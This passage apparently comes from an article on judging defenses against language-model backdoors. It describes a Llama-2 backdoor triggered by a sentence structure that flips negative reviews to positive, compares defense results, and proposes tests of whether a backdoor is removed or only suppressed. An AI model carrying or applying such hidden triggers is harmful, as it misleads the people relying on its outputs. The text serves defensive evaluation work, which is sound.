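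In one comparison by Chapagain and colleagues, a backdoor made Llama-2 label negative movie reviews as positive when they contained a particular sentence structure. After one existing defense, the model mislabeled only 6% of negative reviews with this trigger. But its accuracy on all triggered reviews was 67%, compared with 79% for a model retrained on clean data. Since about half the reviews are positive, the defended model must have mislabeled around 60% of the positive ones. Chapagain and colleagues' own method trained the model to give the same prediction with and without the trigger. This left 20% of the negative reviews mislabeled, but overall accuracy was 79%, the same as for the clean model. A clean model's performance on the same triggered inputs is therefore a better standard than an attack success rate of zero. These results are averages of three runs, and the existing defense's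 accuracy varied widely between them.

A low ASR also doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed. Testers can check by counting how many poisoned examples it takes to train the backdoor into the repaired model and into a model that never had it. If the clean model needs 200 examples to reach an ASR of 50% and the repaired one needs 10, most of the mechanism was probably still there. Testers should also fine-tune the repaired model on clean data, as its next owner might, and measure the ASR again.
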